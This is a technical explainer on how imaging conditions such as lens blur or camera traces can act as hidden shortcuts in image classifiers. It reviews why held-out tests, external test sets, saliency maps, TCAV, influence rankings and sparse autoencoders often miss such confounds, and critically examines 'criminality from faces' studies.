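Two networks whose labels match on every test image may still differ in their confidence, in which parts of the image they respond to, and in how they classify unfamiliar photos. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues gave the first large demonstration of this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Their examples came from image recognition, medical imaging, language processing, health records and genomics.

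"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports results for 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with the same data and procedure, changing only the random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary test photos averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photos, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Two networks could therefore score 25% and 15% on pixelated photos despite having nearly the same accuracy on ordinary ones. The paper also tested 30 BiT networks, which are larger and were first trained on a much bigger photo collection. They too had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary photos, but on low-contrast photos the standard deviation was 1.9 points.

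In the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the seed. The networks had very similar accuracy on the types of camera in the training data, but their accuracy varied noticeably more on a type that the training data did not include. Although this doesn't show that any of these networks used the camera as a cue for the disease, it shows that networks with similar scores in a held-out test on familiar cameras can perform differently on a new camera because of the seed alone.

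D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such failures from structural ones, in which the shortcut improves the held-out score, so the best-scoring model must use it. The heron collection could produce either kind. If many of the birds are small or half hidden, the lens adds information that their shape does not, and every well-trained classifier will use it. If the birds are always clear and the lens always matches the label, a classifier that relies on the bird scores the same as one that relies on the lens, and training could produce either.

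Comparing several networks trained from different seeds can therefore miss a confound, because it reveals underspecification only when the seeds lead to different rules. If the lens is much easier to learn than the bird, every seed may lead to the lens rule, as the near-chance scores of all five kinds of network in the bottle experiment suggest. The networks would then agree because they had all learned to recognize the lens.

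Apicella and colleagues later examined where the differences come from by varying the starting weights, the order of the training data, and dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) one at a time. For tables of numbers such as sound measurements, the starting weights affected the networks' answers most, while for pictures the three sources mattered about equally. Among networks within 3 points of the best on CIFAR-10, at least two disagreed on up to about half of the test pictures. A picture counted towards this share even if only one of as many as 100 networks gave a different answer. On Fashion-MNIST, a simpler set of clothing pictures, the share was typically below 20%.

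Apicella and colleagues also compared networks that gave the same answer to the same picture. Attribution methods often marked different pixels as important for different networks. The researchers warn that these differences don't prove that the networks work differently inside, a problem that affects explanation tools in general.

Confidence could in principle reveal the confound where accuracy doesn't. A network that relies on the bird should be less confident when reeds hide half of it, while one that relies on the lens should be less confident when the background is unusually sharp. But a developer can't infer the cause from average confidence any more than from average accuracy, and nobody knows beforehand how confident a true bird recogniser should be. The developer would have to look through the low-confidence photos for something they have in common, and could easily overlook blurred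 backgrounds.

### Photos from somewhere else

Instead of taking the test photos from the same collection as the training photos, a developer can use photos that other people took with other equipment. An external test set like this can expose the lens rule, but neither a bad score nor a good one is easy to interpret.

A lower score may simply mean that the new photos are harder. The birds could be smaller or younger, or the photos less carefully labeled. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) followed the original procedure as closely as possible to build a new ImageNet test set. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points, which the paper attributed to slightly harder pictures.

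A year later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that most of the drop arose because the researchers had matched the old and new pictures by how often people agreed that a picture showed its label. Few people judged each picture, so some poor pictures got good ratings by luck and entered the new set. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. A ten-point drop in a bird app's external test is therefore weak evidence that the app learned the lens, since the choice of photos can cause a large drop even when they are meant to be equivalent.

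A good external score may mean only that the new photographers have the same habits. Members of another birdwatching club will also photograph herons with zoom lenses, so the lens rule will do well on their photos. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues that many popular external benchmarks have misled the field in this way. On these benchmarks, models with higher ordinary accuracy also have higher external accuracy, which makes shortcuts look harmless. The paper attributes this pattern to benchmarks that don't change the harmful correlations in a way that would penalise a shortcut.

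An average over external photos can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches an external test set for groups of pictures on which the usual pattern does not hold. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at a second, although their average there was high. Because the method looks for bad cases, 75% is an extreme figure, and a typical model should not be expected to match it.

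For models that learn from the web, it's also hard to say which test data counts as external. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that web-scale collections are so varied that they may already include the kind of picture a test set was supposed to hold back. For example, a set of phone photos of herons is not a clean test if the encoder learned from thousands of other phone photos of herons.

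A developer can avoid several of these problems by changing only how the confound and the label are linked in the test set. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares accuracy on three test sets: the original, a balanced one in which the confound and the label are unrelated, and an inverted one in which 95% of the pictures have combinations that were rare in training. The balanced and inverted sets draw on the same pictures, so a fall in accuracy is harder to attribute to a new image source. A model that recognises the object should do about equally well on all three.

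To build the balanced and inverted sets, however, the developer needs to know the value of the confound for every picture, so this method works only for a confound that somebody already suspects. The developer also needs discordant photos to choose from. If every heron photo in the collection was taken with a zoom lens, no selection of those photos can separate the bird from the lens.

### What is missing after training

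A developer who begins to suspect the lenses after training would ideally go back to the training photos, but this is often no longer possible. The finished network is a poor substitute because every photo adjusts the same weights during training, and only the combined result remains. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and none of them records which photos changed it or which lenses were used.

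Examining the photos may not help either. According to Ramos and colleagues, most image datasets don't include EXIF metadata. Pictures in existing datasets have also been through unknown compression and resizing, so even a complete copy of a dataset may reveal little about where each picture came from. Outsiders seldom get a copy, since a company can keep the training data private and publish only the model's weights or a web page that accepts photos.

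The most direct way to test the suspicion would be to retrain the same network on photos without the link and compare the two versions. Training a small classifier on top of a frozen encoder takes little computing, but the photos are hard to get, since a perfectly confounded collection contains none that break the link. Jackson and colleagues could make this comparison only because they had collected a new set of photos in which phone and maker were unrelated. One run of each may not be enough, because part of the difference could come from the random seed.

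Encoders are a harder case because few people outside large organisations can afford to retrain one on hundreds of millions of pictures, and the original collection may no longer be available. Developers keep encoders frozen to preserve what they have learned, but as Ramos and colleagues point out, this also preserves their sensitivity to cameras. A bird app can therefore have a weakness that comes from a collection neither its developer nor its users have ever seen.

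### What an outsider can learn by asking

An outsider who can only submit photos and read the answers can choose which photos to test, an advantage over a developer relying on a held-out score. For example, they can submit only discordant photos, in which an object was taken with the lens normally used for a different class. A single wrong answer could have other causes, so they need enough of these photos to tell a pattern from ordinary mistakes.

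Khanzadeh and colleagues worked out how much such queries can prove in their digit task. Their auditing program began with 3,000 ordinary pictures, a network's answers to them, and a large family of candidate rules based on shape, colour or a mixture. It then repeatedly edited a picture so that the remaining candidates gave different predictions for it, submitted it to the network, and discarded every candidate inconsistent with the network's answer. It stopped when no permitted edit could separate the remaining candidates. Covering all colour changes up to half the range from green to red took 13.6 edits per picture on average. When the network's real rule was among the candidates, the surviving rules predicted its output probability to within 0.05 for every permitted edit, in all 1,728 runs.

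When the real rule was not among the candidates, the program could stop with a wrong result and give no warning. The researchers built three networks with an internal route that none of the candidates described. Predictions about edited pictures were still correct, because the candidates could imitate the networks' behaviour. Such queries can therefore show how a network responds to a set of changes without showing how it produces those responses. When the program was allowed larger changes and could also set one of the networks' internal values, which an outsider usually can't do, 97% of its runs ended in a wrong result. Twenty random checks exposed 69% of these wrong results, so it is worth including some queries that aren't based on any theory about the model.

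The digit task is easy to audit because the researchers knew to test colour and could change it without changing anything else. An outsider can recompress or resize a heron photo in the same way, but can't turn a finished phone photo into the one a zoom lens would have taken from across the marsh.

An outsider can also learn little about the training data from a classifier's answers alone. If a bird app often labels herons in phone photos as pigeons, its developer may have trained it on an unbalanced collection, but the pretrained encoder could also have already been sensitive to the lens, or the herons could be too small in the phone photos. If the answers stay the same when only the lens changes, the outsider has good evidence against a lens shortcut for photos of that kind. The answers could still depend on the water, the season or anything else nobody thought to vary.

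## Why explanation tools miss a confound nobody has named

A classifier's answers and accuracy don't show how it reached those answers. To find out, developers often use explanation tools, which are programs that examine a trained classifier and report which pixels, concepts or training photos its answers depend on. These tools have exposed some confounds, but mostly ones that people can easily see and name.

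### Snow behind the wolves

The best-known success of explanation tools involved a classifier for wolves and huskies. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained it badly, using 20 photos chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

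They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photos with explanations.

The explanations came from a tool called LIME. It divides a photo into patches, hides various combinations of them, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each patch a weight. In the photo of the husky on snow, the patches with the most weight showed snow.

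| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no comparison group that looked at the photos twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from having had longer to think. Still, a jump from 12 to 25 is large. The conditions were also unusually favourable. Two of the ten photos were discordant, whereas ten random photos from the heron collection would more often than not contain none. A highlighted patch of snow is also easy to recognise.

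Ribeiro and colleagues had similar success with text. They compared two programs that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The one with the higher held-out accuracy (94.0% against 88.6%) did worse on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%) because it had learned from giveaways in the posts, such as author names. People who saw explanations were good at picking the program that did better on the web pages, and the cues were again ones a reader could identify.

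### Saliency maps show where, not what

A saliency map gives every pixel a score. The simplest version takes three steps:

1. Choose a photo and a label to explain, such as "heron".
2. Calculate how much the network's heron score would change if each pixel changed slightly. This rate of change is the gradient.
3. Draw the sizes of the gradients as a picture, with the largest brightest.

Several methods refine this. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the photo. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network. Integrated Gradients follows a path from a baseline, often a black picture, to the photo. It averages each pixel's gradient along the path and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the photo and for the baseline.

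That last property lets us calculate how a lens cue appears on the map. Suppose the heron score is 5 points higher for a photo than for a black picture, and that the bird's bill contributes 1 point and the blurred background 4. The bill covers 200 pixels and the background 40,000. If each contribution is spread evenly, a bill pixel gets 1/200 = 0.005 points and a background pixel gets 4/40,000 = 0.0001. The bill is 50 times as bright on the map, although the background contributes four times as much to the score.

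Even a map that did highlight the background would show only where the classifier looks, not which property it uses there. If the map highlighted the out-of-focus reeds behind a heron, most people would conclude that the classifier uses habitat, though it may be using the blur. A network could also detect a long lens by comparing the bird's sharp outline with the blurred area around it. The map might then highlight the outline, which would look like proof that the classifier recognises herons.

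LIME has a different problem because a lens cue may be present in every patch. In the shampoo bottle experiment, networks could usually identify the phone from a tiny square of the picture. If any few patches are enough to identify the camera, hiding the others barely changes the prediction, so LIME gives every patch a low weight.

The same problem affects newer methods that remove parts of a picture. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, 2025) studies vision transformers, which process a picture as a grid of small patches. The method removes one patch at a time and measures the effect. On ImageNet it found cues such as watermarks and background artefacts, which sit in particular places. If a trace filled the whole picture, removing any one patch would not remove it.

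### A concept test needs a concept

Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, works with ideas that people choose instead of pixels:

1. A person picks a concept, such as "long bill", and collects photos that show it and photos that don't.
2. The tool runs all of them through the network and records the output of one layer, a long list of numbers for each photo.
3. It trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups of lists. The weights of this classifier give a direction, the concept vector, along which the lists become more "long-billed".
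4. For each heron photo, it calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's heron score. The TCAV score is the share of heron photos for which it would.

Step 3 alone would be a probe and would show only that the network encodes the concept. Step 4 also measures whether the heron score responds to that concept.

Someone auditing the heron classifier would probably test the concepts "long bill", "grey feathers" and "standing water". All three might get sensible scores even if the classifier relied mostly on the effects of the lens, because each test covers only one concept. To find the lens effect, somebody has to test "blurred background" or "zoom lens" as well.

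They would also have to choose the example photos carefully. If the blurred examples mostly show wildlife and the sharp ones mostly show streets, the concept vector will mix blur with animals. To avoid this, they would need blurred and sharp photos of the same kinds of subject.

### Influential photos look like ordinary herons

The third type of tool looks for the training photos that shaped an answer. It estimates how the loss on a test photo would change if one training photo counted slightly more and the developer retrained the network. Retraining once for every photo would take far too long, so the tool uses an approximation:

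influence = −g(test) · H⁻¹ g(train)

Here g is the gradient of the loss on a photo with respect to the network's weights, and H describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. If training on either photo would move the weights in similar directions, the influence is negative, meaning that counting the training photo more heavily would lower the loss on the test photo. The tool computes the influence of every training photo and ranks the photos by it.

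If a classifier relies on the lens, the training photos that most influence its prediction for a zoom photo of a heron would probably be other zoom photos of herons. A person looking at those photos would see herons, as expected, and might notice that all the backgrounds are blurred. This wouldn't prove much, because 95% of the herons in the collection were taken with zoom lenses. Even if a classifier ignored the lens and its ten most influential herons were in effect a random draw, all ten would be zoom photos about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

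A phone photo of a heron would be a much better test. If the classifier relies on the lens, most of the top-ranked photos should be phone photos, many of them showing pigeons. But someone would choose a phone photo for this reason only if they already suspected the lens.

### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested all three types of tool on networks in which the researchers had planted a fault. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or named dog breeds. In each task, the researchers added a cue to the training pictures of one class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

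They then checked whether the networks used the cue. They took pictures that lacked the cue and that a network had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how often the network switched to the class associated with it. They classed a network as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for each of the three cues.

The study compared pairs of saliency maps using a standard index of visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, it treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across the three tasks and four methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation).

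| Measure | Maps compared | Better if | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | Faulty network's map of a picture with the cue, and an ideal map that marks only the cue | High | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Cause for concern | Faulty and normal networks' maps of a picture without the cue | Low | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| False alarm | Faulty and normal networks' maps of a picture with the cue | Low | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |

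The first measure covers the easy case, where someone already has an image with the cue and knows what to look for. The saliency maps highlighted the tag fairly well but not the blur. Part of the gap may come from the measure, since an ideal map of a blurred background fills a large area evenly, while real saliency maps tend to be speckled. An appendix table also seems to report this comparison for blurred hand X-rays, with much better values of 0.49 to 0.92. The paper does not explain the difference, and its conclusions are based on the lower values.

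The second measure covers a developer who does not know there is a cue and happens to look at pictures without it. If the faulty network's maps look like a normal network's, the developer will have no reason for suspicion. Guided backpropagation did badly, scoring 0.64 to 0.75 across both cues. The other methods scored between 0.22 and 0.42, so their maps did differ. But any two networks will produce somewhat different maps, and the paper gives no figure for two normal networks. A developer also has only one network, with no normal version to compare it with.

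The concept tests did better with visible cues. When the researchers entered the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores of faulty and normal networks differed significantly. The scores did not differ significantly for blur, even when the researchers entered it as a concept. When they tested only the concepts a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and particular finger joints, the faulty networks looked normal for all three cues.

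Adebayo and colleagues also considered ACE, a method that tries to find concepts without a person choosing them. It cuts pictures into segments, groups similar segments and tests each group as a concept. The segmentation isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples. It was ineffective for stripes, and also for blur, because a blurred background has no edge of its own to cut along.

When the test picture contained the cue, the top of a faulty network's influence ranking held more training pictures with the cue, even when the cue was blur. Someone who knew about the cue could use that. But people often judge such a ranking by how many of the top pictures belong to the test picture's own class. That share also rose, so the faulty networks looked more trustworthy than the normal ones by this measure.

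The blurred background is the cue that matters most for lenses, because it resembles what a long lens produces. The resemblance is only partial, because the researchers applied the blur with software, while a real lens blurs distant things more than near ones and comes with differences in perspective, noise and colour. They also class blur as "non-visible", which seems too strong for a photo of a dog. People can see a soft background, but they are used to it, and few would think of it as a reason to call a dog a beagle.

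### False alarms

Saliency maps can also mark a cue that a network doesn't use. Adebayo and colleagues compared normal networks' maps of tagged pictures with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The similarity was 0.41 to 0.63 for bone age and arthritis, and 0.73 to 0.81 for dog breeds. The tag had hardly ever changed these networks' answers, yet their maps highlighted it.

A likely reason is that a tag has sharp, high-contrast edges, which some methods emphasise whether or not the network uses them. Earlier research found that methods like guided backpropagation barely respond to changes in a network's later layers, where the network forms its answer. That would explain why guided backpropagation was best at finding a known tag but also among the worst for false alarms.

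In a bird collection, a photographer's watermark could produce the same effect. The map would highlight the watermark, and the developer would crop it out of every photo and retrain the classifier, but the real problem, the lens, would remain. TCAV seems less prone to this, since it did not flag the normal networks.

### Two hundred people and a faulty dog classifier

In the second part of the study, 200 people judged classifiers of dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Each participant saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training pictures or, in the control condition, only the classifier's predictions. The researchers warned one group that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue and gave the other group no warning. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the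 median ratings.

| | Normal, not warned | Normal, warned | Faulty, not warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had been warned and had TCAV scores gave the faulty classifier a median rating below the midpoint. The researchers conclude that none of the tools works for people who don't know the cue. However, people who used SmoothGrad or TCAV without a warning did rate the faulty classifier one point lower than the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. A rating of 3 still means "maybe", which a developer with a deadline could easily take as approval.

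The wolf study can be reconciled with this one because its participants had help that most developers lack. Ribeiro and colleagues showed both kinds of discordant photo to people who knew about spurious correlations, and asked them how the classifier worked. Most developers have nobody to select such photos for them and no particular reason to ask how the classifier works.

### A program can read what people can't

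Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations may contain the evidence even when people fail to see it. They replaced the human reader with a second classifier, which classifies each explanation as coming from a faulty or a clean network.

For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on those from the other 30 of each. The score is this classifier's accuracy, and 50% is no better than guessing. The pictures came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two sets of simple computer-drawn shapes. The cues were a small square in a corner, a stripe, and random noise over the whole picture.

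| | dSprites, square | dSprites, noise | 3dshapes, square | 3dshapes, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 80% | 72% | 100% | 99% |
| Influential pictures | 89% | 80% | 68% | 70% |
| Concepts | 72% | 74% | 60% | 57% |

The noise results are the most relevant to cameras because noise, like many camera traces, has no specific location in the image. On 3dshapes, saliency maps revealed the noise confound nearly every time. They did so in 98% of cases even for pictures that had no noise and were not in the class associated with it, where a person would see nothing odd.

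The paper also casts doubt on the earlier similarity measures. In a test with artificial explanations, saliency maps made of pure noise scored 0.965 on known signal detection, almost as high as perfect maps, which scored 1. The absolute values that Adebayo and colleagues report are therefore hard to interpret. The contrast between tag and blur is safer to interpret, since both were tested with the same method on the same tasks.

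But the reply doesn't fully support its subtitle, which refers to unknown spurious correlations. The cue was unknown only in the sense that nobody told the second classifier where to look. The researchers had chosen each cue, planted it in 100 networks, and trained a separate detector for it. To check a bird app for a lens shortcut this way, a developer would need dozens of networks that rely on the lens and dozens that don't. A developer with the photos to train the second group could test the app directly on discordant photos. The method would be far more useful if a detector trained on squares and stripes also recognised noise, but the reported scores don't cover that case.

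### Limits that follow from the mathematics

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove limits on saliency methods that have two properties many users find attractive. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the photo and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate contributions from each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's contribution. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another popular method, have both properties.

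The problem appears even with a single feature. Let x be the amount of background blur, with a baseline of 0 and a photo at x = 1, and take two invented models:

- In model A, the heron score rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 2.
- In model B, the heron score falls from 0 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and then rises steadily, passing 0 at x = 1.

A complete method must give blur a score of 2 in model A and 0 in model B. Yet slightly changing the blur in this photo would change model B's output but not model A's, so a developer who relied on the scores would suspect the wrong model.

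Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any photo and any feature, provided that the family of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. If somebody uses the scores to decide whether a model is sensitive to a feature, their worst-case rate of correctly identifying sensitive models and their worst-case rate of correctly identifying insensitive ones add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss.

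This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. The researchers also tested networks trained on three standard sets of small pictures. When they used the scores to predict whether changing a pixel would affect the output, every method did about as well as guessing, including plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. But predicting the effect of one pixel is a harsh test, because people read saliency maps by region. The theorem also doesn't apply to TCAV or influence rankings.

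*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related limit that fits blur better. The result from Bilodeau and colleagues relies on models whose slope changes in inconvenient places, whereas this one holds for very simple functions, as long as one group of features is correlated. Scores for groups of features can describe such a function, but separate scores for each feature can't. Blur is a relation between neighbouring pixels, so a list of pixel scores expresses it poorly.

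Changing the feature many times and watching the output does work, according to Bilodeau and colleagues. In their example, about 20,000 queries are enough to catch more than 90% of the models that are sensitive to any of ten pixels, without wrongly flagging any others. Audits that alter the input use this principle, but somebody still has to choose which feature to change.

### Explaining in frequencies instead of pixels

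Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues did find an unnamed processing cue with an explanation tool, in models that learn without labels. They reported it in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

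One of their models detects manufacturing defects. It compares a photo of a product, such as a bottle or a toothbrush, pixel by pixel with photos of flawless ones, and flags it if even the closest matches differ too much. It did well, with an F1 score (which combines missed defects and false alarms) of 0.92 out of 1. An ordinary map showed that the model responded mostly to the real defects but also, for unexplained reasons, to the background.

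The researchers then added a step that converts the photo into wave patterns of different fineness and back again. This leaves the model's output unchanged but lets the tool score the patterns as well as the pixels. The background response came mostly from the finest patterns. To test whether this mattered, the researchers switched to a resizing method that smooths the picture as it shrinks. Although this improved the pictures, the F1 score fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring all the pictures before they reached the model brought the F1 score back to 0.93.

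The researchers did not have to suspect the resizing beforehand, but they did have to choose terms that could describe the cue simply. For the heron classifier, an explanation in terms of wave patterns might show that the heron score depends on how much fine detail the background contains, a far better hint at the lens than a patch of bright reeds. Wave patterns would help less with a phone maker's colour processing, which would call for a breakdown by colour. The defect detector is also a simple model, and its reliance on fine detail follows fairly directly from comparing pixels.

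The same paper shows that people don't always need to know about a visible cue in advance to find it. Its explanations of why a medical image model treated two chest X-rays as similar pointed to writing on the images, even though the tool was not told which hospital or collection they came from. But writing, like snow, is easy to recognise once a map marks it.

### Searching inside the network

Since 2025, several groups have tried to list what a vision network detects instead of asking about one concept at a time. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies to vision transformers. It converts the list of numbers that one layer produces for an image patch into another list, usually much longer, in which nearly all the entries are zero. It is trained to reconstruct the original list from the few nonzero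 entries. Ideally, each entry, or unit, stands for one recognisable thing. To find out which, a person looks at the pictures that activate the unit most.

This can turn up cues that nobody was looking for. *BlueGlass* (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to Grounding DINO, a program that detects objects in pictures, and found a unit that responds strongly to hands. The paper suggests that the program sometimes uses a hand as a shortcut for the object. This is still unproven, because the unit shows that the program encodes hands but not that its answers depend on them.

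*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) uses a related tool that also estimates how strongly each unit affects later ones. Disabling the ten units most strongly linked to a class cut one CLIP model's average accuracy from 60% to 22%, while disabling random units did not lower it. The links therefore reflect something the network uses.

They then automatically sort the units that strongly affect a class, calling a unit spurious if it is rarely active in pictures of that class and causal if it is often active. On a network trained on ImageNet, this rule identified graffiti as a spurious cue for freight cars and bird feeders as one for hummingbirds, without anyone having to propose those cues.

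The rule would give the wrong answer for the heron collection. A unit for blurred backgrounds would strongly affect the heron score and be active in up to 95% of the heron photos, so the rule would classify it as causal. The rule finds cues that appear occasionally, but the most dangerous confounds appear in nearly every photo of their class. Chen and colleagues combine pictures from three collections to try to avoid the bias of any one. This helps more with graffiti than with lenses, because the people who photographed the herons in all three collections probably stood equally far away.

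They also used the tool to repair a classifier on Waterbirds. Its accuracy on water birds in front of land rose from 48% to 71%, while its accuracy on land birds in front of land fell from 98% to 95%. But they had to sort training pictures by background to find the units to disable, so this part of the method again depends on a cue that somebody has named.

Another way to automate the search is to generate a list of candidate cues and test each one. *SpurLens* (2025) does this for chat models that accept pictures. It uses an object detector to find pictures with and without each cue, then measures how much the model's performance differs between the two groups. This works for a cue like a bird feeder, but not for focal length, which isn't an object the detector can locate in a picture.

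A sparse autoencoder might still give a person a fair chance of noticing background blur. An influence ranking would mostly show herons, but the pictures that most activate a blur unit could include footballers, portraits and flowers, and an attentive viewer might realise that they share a blurred background. But Stojnić and colleagues describe camera and processing traces as largely invisible to people, so the top pictures for a unit that detects one camera maker's sharpening might seem to have nothing in common. A viewer would probably dismiss that unit as noise unless the files still recorded which camera had taken them.

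## Published cases in which imaging conditions matched the label

Explanation tools seldom reveal a confound that nobody already suspects, so critics of a published classifier often start with the images instead. They check where the images in each class came from and look for differences in camera, file format or setting. They usually find some, but showing that the classifier used them is harder.

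A confound is possible if some property of the pictures correlates with the label and leaves a trace in the classifier's input. It is proven for a particular classifier if that classifier's answers are shown to depend on the property. Signs of this are that the answers change when only the property is altered, or that accuracy falls on discordant pictures, where the property and the label no longer go together. The table of lenses for the heron collection shows a possible confound, and proving one would require a test on discordant pictures.

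A possible confound can be enough to reject a paper's conclusion, because high accuracy then doesn't show what the network recognises. But a critic who says the network used the confound also needs proof.

### Criminality from faces

Two teams have reported that a network can tell criminals from other people by their faces. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) defends an accuracy of 89.5% on Chinese identity photos. Hashemi and Hall (2020) reported 97% on mugshots and photos from research collections.

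Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, argue that the task makes no sense. A person's face does not change when they plan a crime, commit it or hear the verdict, so photos from different times in their life cannot be sensibly labelled. They attribute the high accuracies to how the two teams collected their pictures.

Hashemi and Hall took 5,000 mugshots from a collection of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and 5,000 faces from five other collections. They cropped the mugshots to the face, and every picture ended up grey and 128 by 128 pixels in size, so the two classes looked comparable. Bowyer and colleagues list what still separated them:

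| | "Criminal" | "Non-criminal" |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One NIST collection | Five other collections |
| In front of the camera | Printed mugshots | Living people |
| Camera | One Kodak model | Various |
| Original file format | PNG, which loses no detail | JPG, which does |
| Original colour | Grey | Colour, which the researchers converted to grey |

Every difference in the table matches the label completely, so a network that detected any one of them could score 100% without learning anything about faces. The classes also differed in sex ratio, with women making up 4% of the "criminals" and 25% of the others. A rule that labels every man a criminal and every woman innocent would therefore be right 61% of the time.

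Hashemi and Hall had noticed part of the problem. They wrote that the mugshots came from a different source, with a different camera, lighting, angle, distance, background and resolution. They thought these differences "might have slightly contributed", and that it would be too ambitious to claim that the accuracy generalises easily. The list is reasonable, but they offered no measurement to support "slightly". They later withdrew the paper because, according to the retraction notice, they had not sought approval from their ethics committee. The retraction therefore does not settle whether the differences between the pictures affected the accuracy.

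Wu and Zhang tried harder to remove the camera's influence. They used identity photos of 1,856 Chinese men without beards or scars. The 730 photos of criminals came from police sources, and the other 1,126 came from the web. They cropped and aligned the faces, shrank them to 80 by 80 pixels, removed the colour, evened out the brightness and filtered out compression noise. Then they ran several checks.

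In one check, they assigned the labels at random and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell to 48%, which is good evidence against overfitting but no evidence against a confound, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with the camera as well as with the face. A classifier that had learned to identify herons by the lens would also lose accuracy if it were retrained on shuffled bird labels.

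"Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images" also reports a check in which random noise was added to the photos to hide any signature of the camera. The network's accuracy dropped from 89.5% to 76.9%, and the paper presents the remaining accuracy as a sign that the network didn't depend on the camera. But always answering "non-criminal" would be right 61% of the time, so the noise removed more than 40% of the network's advantage over that baseline. The lost accuracy may have come from camera traces or from fine detail in the faces, and the test doesn't distinguish between them. Noise also hides only faint traces, so differences in lighting or distance would remain.

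Wu and Zhang also trained simpler classifiers on only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. These were right 79% to 84% of the time. They call the positions "invariant to source cameras", which is true for sensor noise and compression but not for the camera's distance, which changes the proportions of a face in a photo.

Facial expression is another possible confound. The angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was about a fifth smaller in the criminals, and a smile would make that angle larger. Wu and Zhang reply that they controlled for smiling, though not for faint expressions, and that their Chinese colleagues found the non-criminal faces only somewhat more relaxed. They also say that employers such as law firms and estate agents took most of the non-criminals' photos for their websites, while the criminals' photos were government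 identity pictures. People probably try to look friendlier for an employer's website. Wu and Zhang concede that they could not control for social status, and they expect that accuracy would drop if they did.

### A demonstration with two unrelated collections

Bowyer and colleagues then built a "criminality" detector that they knew to be meaningless. They took 1,721 frontal faces from the NIST mugshots and 1,721 from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a common research collection, and described each picture by the directions of the edges in it. A simple classifier trained on 60% of the pictures told the two collections apart with 95.86% accuracy on the rest. It also labelled as criminals 63% of 689 faces from a third collection, FERET, whose subjects presumably have few or no convictions.

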